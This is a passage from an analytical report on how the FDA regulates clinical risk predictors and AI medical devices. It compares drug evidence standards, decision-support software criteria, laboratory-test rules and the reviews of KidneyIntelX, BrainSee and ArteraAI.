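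The new default is closer to existing practice than one might think from the announcement. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals had most often been supported by a single study since 2017. The average number of supporting studies per approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study*.

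### Surrogates and single-arm trials

Drug trials do not always measure benefits that patients would notice. The FDA prefers outcomes that reflect how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", but it also accepts surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used to predict such a benefit. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases. After accelerated approval, the company normally has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

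The FDA had granted 333 accelerated approvals on surrogate endpoints by the end of June 2025, according to its list, *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). Most were for cancer drugs. AJMC reports that 50 of the 206 granted between 2013 and 2024 were for diseases other than cancer.

Surrogates can work very well, but they can also be misleading. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that deaths from the disease then fell sharply nationwide. In 2019 the FDA gave voxelotor accelerated approval because it raised haemoglobin in people with sickle cell disease, but Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2024 after later data suggested that patients taking it had more pain crises and deaths.

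A confirmatory trial may not show whether a drug helps patients if it uses another surrogate. RAPS, a news service for regulatory professionals, reported the concern that once the FDA has converted an accelerated approval to a regular one based on such a trial, it cannot demand further trials. The company then has little reason to run one that might show no benefit.

In a single-arm trial, every patient receives the drug, so there is no control group. Its results can be convincing if tumours that almost never shrink without treatment do shrink. They are much weaker evidence for conditions like chronic kidney disease, in which patients decline at different speeds.

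*Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024* shows how common these exceptions are. Of 54 drugs approved that year, 28% relied solely on single-arm trials and 52% had at least one placebo-controlled trial. Half of the drugs had trials with 193 participants or fewer. Many of the drugs were for rare diseases, which partly explains the small trials.

Surrogates are common even in pivotal trials. *Novel drug approvals in 2020 continue trend of fewer preapproval pivotal trials* (Craven, 2022) reports that surrogates were the primary outcome in slightly less than half of the pivotal trials behind new drugs approved in 2020. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* examined 67 trials from two decades. Survival was the sole primary outcome in 45% of them, and surrogates such as tumour shrinkage were the only primary outcomes in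 42%.

Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast between drugs and AI devices when they write that drugs cannot be adopted "without proof of clinical impact", though the gap is still wide. They found linked trials with patient-centred outcomes, such as death or serious illness, for only three of 1,357 AI devices. They may have missed some trials because they relied on links in FDA summaries.

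A predictor's accuracy is a kind of surrogate because it stands in for the benefit patients are supposed to get. For drugs, the FDA wants evidence that effects on a surrogate go along with effects on patients' health. Few predictors have comparable evidence, and the radiotherapy example shows that a rise in AUC can accompany more deaths.

### A tablet and a risk score

Drug regulation works partly because of what drugs are like. The kidney tool shares few of these properties with an SGLT2 inhibitor:

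| Property | SGLT2 inhibitor | Kidney tool |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | The same compound in every tablet | The maker can change the model, and laboratories can change its inputs |
| Dose | Milligrams, chosen through trials | No true dose; the clinic sets the referral threshold |
| Route to an effect | Acts on the patient's body | Acts through a doctor's decisions |
| Blinding | A placebo can look identical | Doctors know whether they have a score |
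| Similar products | Often have similar effects | May have different effects in use |
| Direct harm | Side effects | None, but it can lead to harmful decisions |

Regulators can apply a trial's result to tablets made years later because the tablets' composition is fixed. A simple predictor can also stay fixed. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for example, is a published formula that anyone can use unchanged. Epic's second sepsis model cannot be fixed in the same way, because each hospital system tunes its own version. But drug law can also cover products that differ between patients. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a framework for gene-editing and RNA therapies tailored to very small numbers of patients. The framework relies on knowing the genetic cause of the disease and how the therapy corrects it, and a risk score has no comparable mechanism.

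The comparison between a drug's dose and a prediction model's threshold is looser. A drug company can test 20 mg and 50 mg and recommend one of them everywhere, but no single threshold would have suited every hospital that tested Epic's second sepsis model.

A drug's effect depends somewhat on the clinic, though much less than a prediction tool's performance does. Patients forget tablets, and hospitals differ in the other care they provide. This is one reason the FDA wants trials to reflect current US practice.

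The lack of blinding limits which outcomes a predictor trial can safely use. The FDA warns that a drug trial may not count as evidence if side effects reveal who is taking the drug and the main outcome, such as how far patients walk in six minutes, is open to bias. The Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial is stronger because it measured deaths, which are much less open to such bias.

Evidence from similar drugs can help confirm a single drug trial. Borrowing evidence would be risky for predictors because similar tools can have different results. The Taiwanese alert was followed by fewer deaths, but a related tool made no detectable difference. Prasad and Makary say that a second trial may be necessary when a product's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific". A score fits that description well because it might lead to a prescription, a referral or nothing at all. The reasoning behind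 the one-trial default therefore gives little support for accepting a single trial of a predictor.

Prediction tools have no side effects, which is the best argument for requiring less evidence for them than for medicines, at least when doctors do not use the tools to withhold care.

### Reanalysing a failed Alzheimer's trial

Companies can also use a progression predictor to choose patients for a drug trial. Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, tried this on a trial that had already failed. The trial, AMARANTH, tested lanabecestat, a drug that blocks an enzyme that helps produce beta-amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease. It enrolled about 2,200 people with early Alzheimer's, according to *Turning failure into success*. The drug lowered amyloid but did not significantly benefit patients'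 memory and thinking, and the sponsors stopped the trial early. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* describes other drugs of this type that had also lowered amyloid without helping cognition.

The Cambridge researchers trained their model on 256 people from a separate research cohort, 156 of whom had declined. The model uses amyloid on a brain scan, grey matter density in a region important for memory, and the APOE4 gene variant. It learns a typical profile for stable people, another for declining people, and a weight for each input. A patient's score depends on the weighted distance from the stable profile. The researchers classed scores between 0 and 1 as slow progression and scores above 1 as rapid, using cut-offs they had set from the build-up of tau, another Alzheimer's protein. In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.94.

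They then scored 1,354 AMARANTH patients using data from before treatment. Amyloid fell in both groups. Among slow progressors, patients on 50 mg declined 46% less over two years than those on placebo (p = 0.016), as measured by the CDR-SOB, a scale that rates memory, judgement and daily functioning. The 20 mg dose had no significant effect, and neither did treating rapid progressors. The researchers calculated that a new trial would need 82 patients per group if it enrolled only slow progressors, compared with 762 if it also enrolled rapid progressors.

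The result is a good reason to run another trial but weak evidence that the drug works. The researchers chose this way of dividing the patients after the trial had failed. They compared two doses with placebo in two groups on two cognitive scales, making eight comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.016 or lower would be about 12%. On the other scale, the ADAS-Cog13, slow progressors on 50 mg declined 39% less than those on placebo, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The paper's methods section lists the ADAS-Cog13 as the primary outcome and the CDR-SOB as a secondary outcome.

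The placebo group raises another doubt. If the model had separated slow from rapid decliners, placebo patients in the two groups should have worsened at different rates. Their rates differed significantly on the ADAS-Cog13 but not on the CDR-SOB (p = 0.38). The slow group also started with less amyloid and better cognitive scores, and 60% of its placebo patients had moved into the rapid category two years later. The model may therefore measure how advanced the disease is as much as how fast it will progress.

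Some evidence supports the finding. Researchers built the model on data from different patients, and a test of whether the two groups responded differently to treatment over time was significant at the 5% level. Two later amyloid-lowering drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, also slowed decline in early disease. But the estimate of 82 patients per group assumes the observed effect is the true one, and effects that researchers single out because they are significant tend to be exaggerated. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would need about 330 patients per group. It would also have to screen many more people, since the model classed most AMARANTH patients as rapid progressors. Several of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, which co-developed the drug.

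### How drug regulators assess these models

Choosing patients in this way is called enrichment. FDA guidance from 2019 separates prognostic enrichment, which selects patients likely to have the outcome, from predictive enrichment, which selects those likely to respond to the drug. Restricting a kidney trial to patients above the 5% referral threshold would be prognostic enrichment. The Cambridge researchers built a prognostic model and used it to look for patients who respond, a use that requires separate evidence.

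In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed seven steps for assessing AI that produces evidence for decisions about drugs. The company defines the question, states the model's role and rates the risk. It then plans how to test the model, carries out the tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The risk rating depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a mistake would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's predictions determine which trial participants can go home without overnight monitoring. The risk is high because the decision depends on the model alone and an error could be fatal.

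The EMA's 2024 paper on AI in medicines takes a similar approach and advises against letting a model keep learning during a pivotal trial. The agency had already accepted one use of progression predictors in 2022. In that method, a model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would do on placebo, and statisticians adjust the trial's results for the prediction:

patients needed with adjustment = patients needed without it × (1 − r²)

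If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes (r) is 0.5, the trial needs a quarter fewer patients. If the model predicts poorly, the trial loses some statistical power, but random assignment still keeps the comparison fair.

Patients have no such protection when a doctor relies on the same prediction in a clinic. Health Innovation East England, part of the National Health Service, is supporting work to bring the Cambridge model into clinical care, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines*. Doctors would use the model on individual patients, and medical-device rules could then apply to the software.

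## Which predictors US law treats as medical devices

In the United States, software that measured grey matter on a patient's brain scan, as the Cambridge model requires, would be a medical device. A predictor that uses only routine blood results might not be. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, so its makers can sell it without asking the FDA. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, all of which concern its intended purpose:

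1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
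4. It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This nonbinding guidance, issued on January 29, replaced a version from January 6. Software that meets all four criteria can still be regulated as a device, because Congress did not exempt the highest-risk class of devices. Congress also let the health secretary, after a public comment period, regulate other software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

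### Applying the criteria to four predictors

The FDA treats demographic details and single test results, such as a potassium level, as medical information, so the kidney tool's inputs fit the first two criteria. The inputs must also be recognized as relevant to the patient's care, which guidelines and published studies can establish. Filtration rate and urine albumin easily meet this requirement.

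Software that uses repeated measurements is harder to classify, because readings taken close together can form a "pattern", and software that analyzes a pattern fails the first criterion. In the FDA's examples, software can interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and remain exempt, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings form a pattern, as do repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a marker of heart damage. A kidney tool that compared creatinine results from yearly check-ups would probably meet the criterion. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the boundary between a few readings and a pattern is still unclear.

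The kidney tool may fail the third criterion. The FDA accepts software that gives a doctor a list of options, but not software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A single risk figure appears to be such an output. The maker could avoid the problem by showing the doctor a list of options instead. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software analyses the glucose results of a patient with prediabetes and lists possible next steps, including referral to a specialist. Another uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list ways of checking whether the disease has progressed. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion even if it offers a list.

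The FDA recommends that a maker seeking to meet the fourth criterion state the tool's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how developers built and tested it, and alert the doctor to missing data. The kidney tool's maker could do all of this. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion even if it is well documented, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

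A predictor that analyses an MRI scan fails the first two criteria. *FDA Clears First MRI-Derived AI Software for Assessing Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (Hall, 2026) describes TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared as a device in October 2026. The software uses MRI scans, pathology and clinical data to estimate the risk that certain breast cancers will return within five and ten years. Analysing the scan is enough to make it a device, even though such a prediction is hardly urgent. A radiologist's written report of the same scan counts as medical information, so a predictor that used only the report could pass both criteria.

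An electrocardiogram trace is likewise a pattern, whereas a doctor's note that the trace shows an irregular rhythm is medical information. Software that analyzes the trace, like the Taiwanese mortality alert, would therefore be a device in the United States.

The last predictor uses acceptable inputs but gives doctors no way to check it. The FDA's closest example is software that uses medical records and mammogram reports to list follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth because the maker does not properly disclose the inputs, whether the development and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

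A complex or proprietary model can still meet the criteria. The FDA lists AI and machine learning among the methods a maker might describe, and it asks for a summary of the general approach, not the code. Covington notes that the agency does not directly explain how AI products could meet the criteria.

### What changed for risk scores in 2026

Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the earlier guidance, from September 2022. In that guidance, the FDA classed any risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so software that produced one failed the third criterion. The agency worried about automation bias and thought doctors were more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than one item from a list.

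In January 2026 the FDA deleted both the statement about risk scores and the one about single answers. It did not say that risk scores meet the third criterion. Software that gives a specific output still fails that criterion, but the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over some of it, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules. To qualify, the software must meet all the other criteria, and there must be only one "clinically appropriate" option, a term the FDA does not define.

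That last condition makes sense for software that recommends a particular antibiotic. It is less clear how it applies to a risk calculator, which always gives one number, but the FDA's examples include risk calculators. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained on the FDA's behalf which criteria the regulated variants fail. The table combines their explanations with two more examples from the guidance.

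| What the software predicts or detects | Does the FDA intend to enforce device rules? |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No |
| The same events, using genetic data of unproven relevance as well | Yes; fails criteria 1 and 2 |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Yes; fails criterion 4 |
| Death and complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, from clinical characteristics and published evidence | No |
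| The same outcomes, using scans or genetic data as well | Yes; fails criteria 1 and 2 |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Yes; fails criterion 4 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from readings such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Yes; fails criteria 3 and 4 |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alarm for staff | Yes; fails criteria 3 and 4 |

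The kidney tool resembles the cardiovascular calculator, and its five-year prediction is far from urgent. Its advice to refer a patient also resembles another example, in which software recommends either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon for chronic back pain. The tool is therefore probably a device for which the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules. Epic's sepsis model, which issues alerts, appears to be regulated.

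Predictions between these extremes are harder to classify. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA does not say how far in the future a predicted event must be for a tool to escape review. The examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days. In the heart failure example, the FDA calls the decision time-critical but does not say how soon the predicted admission would be.

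On January 29, the FDA made only a minor correction to the January 6 version. It removed leftover wording that made urgency a reason to fail the third criterion, and kept urgency as a consideration under the fourth. Several examples in the corrected version still cite both criteria for urgent software.

### Exempt software and unenforced rules

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the device rules do not apply to it. The cardiovascular calculator fails one criterion, so it is still legally a device, and its maker depends on the FDA's stated intention not to enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger see little practical difference for developers, except that the FDA can withdraw its policy. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* blurs the legal distinction by describing software with a single recommendation as potentially "non-device".

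In either case, the maker does not have to show the FDA that the predictor is accurate before doctors use it. The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring evidence. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation results and data, so that doctors can judge whether the tool suits their patients and see which groups it has not been tested on. But the agency sets no minimum AUC, does not ask for a calibration curve, and does not require a trial showing that patients benefit. It also allows makers to meet the criterion in other ways. A maker could apparently report mediocre accuracy at one hospital and still meet the criterion, as long as doctors could understand the report.

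Drug law is stricter on this point, because a company must get a new medicine approved even if it gives doctors a clear account of its trials.

### Predictors sold as laboratory tests

A laboratory can also sell a prediction as part of a blood test that measures several proteins. Renalytix took a similar test, KidneyIntelX.dkd, through FDA review. But for decades the FDA generally did not enforce device rules on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses.

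In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended this policy over four years. It estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 existing tests of all kinds at 1,181 laboratories. A laboratory trade association and a society of molecular pathologists sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that Judge Sean Jordan held that a device is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform using such objects. He compared the test to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the X-ray machine is.

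The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the agency restored the old wording of its regulation, according to the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*. The laboratories remain under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which requires qualified staff, quality controls, inspections and regular proficiency testing.

The FDA had argued in court that this law covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. For a predictor, this law would cover whether the laboratory measures the proteins correctly, and device law would cover whether the test correctly predicts who will get worse. If the FDA is right, a laboratory could pass its inspections while selling an inaccurate risk score.

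The ruling does not help every company that calls its product a laboratory test. According to Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, a test still needs clearance or approval unless a single laboratory designs, makes and uses it. A software company that sold its formula to many laboratories would have trouble meeting that condition. Papagiannopoulos notes that the court did not explain what happens when more than one organization develops a test.

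Judge Jordan also objected that if laboratories' tests had always been devices, as the FDA claimed, the whole industry had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by a policy the agency could revoke at any time. Makers of cardiovascular risk calculators are now in a similar position, although they have the agency's examples in writing.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

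The FDA's guidance does not discuss predictors that hospitals build for their own patients. The four criteria depend on what software does and who uses it, with no exception for hospitals that write their own. On that reading, a hospital's own kidney score has the same status as a company's, and its own sepsis alarm is a device. The guidance does not make clear whether the FDA would enforce the rules against the hospital. A separate policy for home-built models would need to define them, and Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital system tunes for itself, would be a difficult case.

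A hospital would have difficulty extending the 2025 ruling on laboratory tests to its model by arguing that the model, too, is part of a professional service and not a physical object. Congress excluded only some software from the device definition in 2016, which implies that other software can be a device.

### Whether doctors can judge a score for themselves

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a simple published formula. A doctor using the Kidney Failure Risk Equation can see its four inputs, read the validation studies, and realize that a patient's creatinine is misleading because she has had a leg amputated.

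Industry lawyers also argued that the 2022 guidance was stricter than the law. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* points out that the third criterion requires only that software support professionals or provide recommendations. Congress did not mention risk scores, urgency or the number of options. Covington adds that the guidance seemed to require software to provide a list of options even when only one was medically sensible. According to the National Law Review, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those concerned that developers would limit their products' capabilities to avoid regulation.

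However, reading about a model is a weak substitute for testing it. Riley and colleagues' simulations showed that even 100 patients can be too few to tell whether a model is well calibrated, and a family doctor may never follow that many high-risk patients for five years. A doctor can notice that an input is wrong, but has little chance of noticing that a predicted risk of 8% should have been 4%. Complex models make this harder, because developers can explain in a plain-language summary how they trained a neural network without showing why it gave a particular patient a high score.

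Automation bias is a further objection, because a doctor who can check a score may not do so. The FDA warns that doctors may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Cooley complains that the agency supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The paper's findings may not apply to a family doctor's clinic, though its age does not make it wrong. It is about time-critical decisions, so it supports the FDA's rule on urgent software better than it supported the agency's old objection to single answers. The agency cited no new evidence when it dropped that objection.

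Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, think the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety, since risk scores that haven't been properly validated could endanger patients.

The lung transplant example shows why slow decisions can also be dangerous. On IMDRF's grid, this software would probably fall in category III, the second highest, because it helps guide treatment in a critical condition. A team that sees a high predicted risk of death might decide against the transplant, so van Amsterdam and colleagues' warning about self-fulfilling predictions applies. Yet the FDA does not intend to check the software's accuracy before doctors use it.

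## What the FDA asks for before authorizing a predictor

A predictor that analyses scans or triggers an alarm generally needs the FDA's authorization before a company can sell it. How much the company must prove depends on how risky the FDA considers that type of device and whether a similar one is already on the market.

### The 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices carry the least risk, and most need no FDA review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and many must meet special controls, which are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device, such as a particular test or a warning on the label. Class III is for the highest-risk devices, but a new type of device also falls into it by default until the FDA classifies it.

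| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly class II devices that resemble one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device |
| De Novo | New types of device with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls for that type |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical evidence |

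Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 devices the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had gone through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through PMA, and two were exempt.

In a 510(k) submission, the maker names an earlier device, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions and the maker shows with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

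The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain. If the first device detects 90% of cases, and reviewers accept each successor whose sensitivity is within two percentage points of its predicate's, the fifth successor could detect only 80%. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for results measured against patients' actual outcomes. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

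Most chains of AI predictors begin with a De Novo request, in which a company asks the FDA to move a new type of device out of class III. If the FDA agrees, it defines the type, writes the special controls and lets the company sell the product. Other companies can then submit similar products through 510(k).

The FDA can also open the 510(k) route to devices that used to need a PMA. In March 2026 it did this for two kinds of device that help doctors detect melanoma, moving them from class III to class II with special controls (FDA, 2026).

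"Reasonable assurance" is a more flexible standard than the "substantial evidence" required for medicines, because FDA regulations allow developers to meet it with studies that lack matched controls, or even with well-documented case histories.

### The 2025 draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's most detailed advice on submissions for AI devices is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reports that the 67-page document defines *validation* as confirming that the finished product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. AI developers often use the word for curating data or tuning a model, but the FDA asks companies to keep to its definition.

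According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the FDA wants companies to test performance on data from sites that did not supply the training data. It also wants them to describe how they cleaned the training data, but to leave the test data uncleaned. If a company removes blurred scans before testing, its results cannot show how the software handles the blurred scans that clinics will produce.

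The agency also recommends that companies write their statistical analysis plan in advance, including the patient subgroups they will examine. Otherwise a company could search through many subgroups and report only those in which the model did well. The right subgroups depend on the device. For the kidney tool, they might include older patients and people whose muscle mass makes creatinine misleading.

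Companies should also show that users can operate the device and understand its output. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that labelling explain the model's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limitations. Companies can put the main points in a model card, which is a short summary in a standard format. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidance's appendices suggest formats for presenting performance results and other parts of a submission.

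A company that followed this advice would avoid many of the faults common in published validation studies, such as testing at a single hospital. But it would not have to compare patients whose doctors had the tool with patients whose doctors did not.

Even the final version of the draft guidance would only be a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the agency's B-list, below the guidance documents ranked as most urgent. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026. In April, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the centre still planned to issue the final guidance. The FDA's review of a breast cancer predictor it cleared in May lists other guidance documents but not the draft.

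### Three predictors that the FDA authorized

The FDA publishes summaries of its De Novo decisions, which show what evidence it accepted for particular products. The three products below all predict how a disease will progress.

| | KidneyIntelX.dkd | BrainSee | ArteraAI Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 2023 | January 2024 | July 2025 |
| Main input | Blood proteins and routine laboratory results | MRI scan and cognitive test scores | Images of biopsy slides |
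| Patients analysed | 657 | 198 | 886 |
| Main outcome | Lasting 40% fall in kidney function within 5 years | Alzheimer's dementia within 5 years | Spread of the cancer within 10 years |
| Main result | Outcome in 41.8% of the high-risk group and 4.6% of the low-risk group | Sensitivity 73%, specificity 96% | Estimated risk 28.1% in the high-risk group and 3.3% in the low-risk group |

Renalytix and Darmiyan, the maker of BrainSee, both tested their products on data from past patients. Artera must have done so too, since the outcome its product predicts took up to ten years to appear.

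#### KidneyIntelX.dkd

Renalytix took its samples from one biobank, which had collected them at ten clinical sites. The main outcome was a warning sign of kidney failure, and few patients developed kidney failure itself. None of the 374 patients with a low result did, compared with 7 of 228 with a moderate result and 10 of 55 with a high one. The rate was higher at each risk level, as one would hope, but the FDA noted that the study was too small to test these differences statistically.

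The FDA also concluded that the test performed similarly in most major subgroups, but some of these were very small. Only 13 patients with a high result had started with a filtration rate of at least 60. Their estimated five-year risk of decline was 45.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 82%. For patients with a high result and a lower starting rate, the estimate was 76.9%. A high result may therefore mean quite different risks for different patients, but the study had too few patients to tell.

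Other substances in the blood can also distort the measurements. Renalytix simulated a worst case in which each of the six inputs was off by 10%. These errors could have moved 23% of moderate results to low and 20% of high results to moderate, but no high results to low.

Before the FDA's decision, doctors could use a version of the test that Renalytix sold as a laboratory-developed test. About 10,000 US patients had received it by then, according to company figures in Fierce Biotech's *Renalytix scores long-awaited FDA de novo nod for AI-powered kidney disease test*.

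#### BrainSee

BrainSee is for people aged 55 to 95 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, meaning their memory is clearly impaired but they can still manage daily life. The software combines brain volumes measured on an MRI scan with age, sex and two cognitive test scores to produce a number from 0 to 100. A number above 50 means the patient more closely resembles people who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years than people who did not.

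This number is not a probability, so a patient who scores 80 does not necessarily have an 80% risk. Innolitics' *BrainSee*, which reproduces the FDA's review, describes a usability test with 15 doctors. Most completed all the critical tasks, but three errors occurred because a user misunderstood the output or the software's purpose.

Darmiyan tested BrainSee's accuracy on records from 27 North American sites, aiming for a sensitivity and a specificity above 70%. Specificity was well above the goal, with three false positives among 80 patients who did not develop dementia. Sensitivity was 73%, but its confidence interval ran from 65% to 81%, so the true figure could be below the goal. The FDA accepted the sensitivity result because falsely reassured patients would probably continue to receive follow-up for their memory problems.

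The excluded patients are a greater concern. Another 209 people met the selection criteria, but Darmiyan left them out because their five-year outcomes were unknown. Most had not been followed for the full five years. Of the 198 patients analysed, 118 (60%) developed dementia, but leaving out people with incomplete follow-up usually makes decline look more common than it is.

In the study, the positive predictive value was 97%, and 71% of patients with a reassuring result remained free of dementia. If none of the 209 missing patients had declined, the rate of decline would be 29%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would then be 89%, and 90% of reassuring results would be correct. The missing patients may also have been sicker or harder to classify than the others, in which case the sensitivity and specificity could be wrong too.

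Darmiyan also included only scans that an expert had judged to be of good quality. About 90% of the patients were White. The FDA acknowledged that BrainSee might perform differently in other groups and required a further study after the product went on sale. The study must also record what happens to patients who receive a wrong result, including how doctors treat them. Darmiyan announced that the FDA had approved its plan for the study (*Darmiyan Receives FDA Approval for Post Market Surveillance Study of BrainSee*, BioSpace).

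The FDA turned these concerns into special controls that later software of this type must meet. Manufacturers must test accuracy on representative patients whose data were not used in development, show that users can interpret the output, and state on the label which groups the software has not been tested in. They must also collect data after launch unless the FDA decides this is unnecessary. Patients must receive an explanation of the output and of the risks if it is wrong.

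#### ArteraAI Prostate

ArteraAI Prostate analyses digital images of biopsy slides from men whose prostate cancer has not spread. It rates each man's risk of metastasis (spread to distant parts of the body) and his risk of dying from the cancer as low, intermediate or high. Artera trained the model on patients from several randomized trials and other studies, including 1,133 who had a metastasis.

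The categories are clearly ordered by risk, but the figures for African American men are troubling. They made up only 72 of the 886 patients in the validation study. Those in the low category had an estimated ten-year risk of metastasis of 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other men in that category. An African American man with a "low" result may thus have had a higher risk than the study average of 8.1%. With so few patients, this could easily be chance, and the FDA advised doctors to bear the small number in mind.

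This uncertainty matters because the product is partly for men considering active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it shows signs of progressing. A falsely low result could persuade a man to put off treatment he needs.

In its decision letter, the FDA (2025) set special controls similar to BrainSee's. Makers of such software must provide evidence that its results are reproducible, along with clinical data from representative patients who are independent of the development data. They must analyse relevant subgroups and state on the label when the software may fail. Unlike BrainSee's, these controls do not require a study after launch. The letter also authorized a plan that lets Artera add new slide scanners without a new submission.

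### From prostate cancer to breast cancer

Artera soon used its prostate product as the predicate for ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk that a common type of early breast cancer will spread within five or ten years. Artera submitted it through 510(k) in December 2025, and the FDA found it substantially equivalent to the prostate product on May 4, 2026. The review took four and a half months, compared with about eight for the prostate product and more than 15 for BrainSee.

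The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares a breast cancer test with the prostate cancer test used as its precedent. Both are software products that apply deep learning to images of stained tissue and estimate the risk of distant spread to help doctors make decisions. Their differences include the type of cancer, how doctors obtain the tissue, and the number of risk categories. The breast test also uses the patient's age, the size of the tumour and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes.

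The special controls require clinical data for each product of this type, so Artera could not rely on its prostate results alone and carried out a retrospective study of 1,271 breast cancer patients at three US sites. The estimated ten-year risk of metastasis was 2.8% in the low-risk group and 16.6% in the high-risk group.

Abulibdeh and colleagues' concern about predicates therefore needs a qualification. In this case, the company still had to test its new product's accuracy under the 510(k) route. But the FDA required the same kind of evidence as it had for the prostate product, and that did not include evidence of benefit to patients.

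The breast study also has weaknesses. One site contributed 81% of its patients. In the high-risk group, the ten-year risk was 6.4% for African American patients and 20.1% for White patients, but the lower figure is based on only four metastases among 63 patients.

Artera also chose the boundary between low and high risk so that each group would be clinically interpretable and large enough for later statistical tests. This is a reasonable way to plan a study, but it does not weigh the harm of undertreating one patient against the harm of overtreating another. Some of the data used to set the boundary came from patients who joined a trial between 1981 and 1988, and breast cancer treatment has changed greatly since then.

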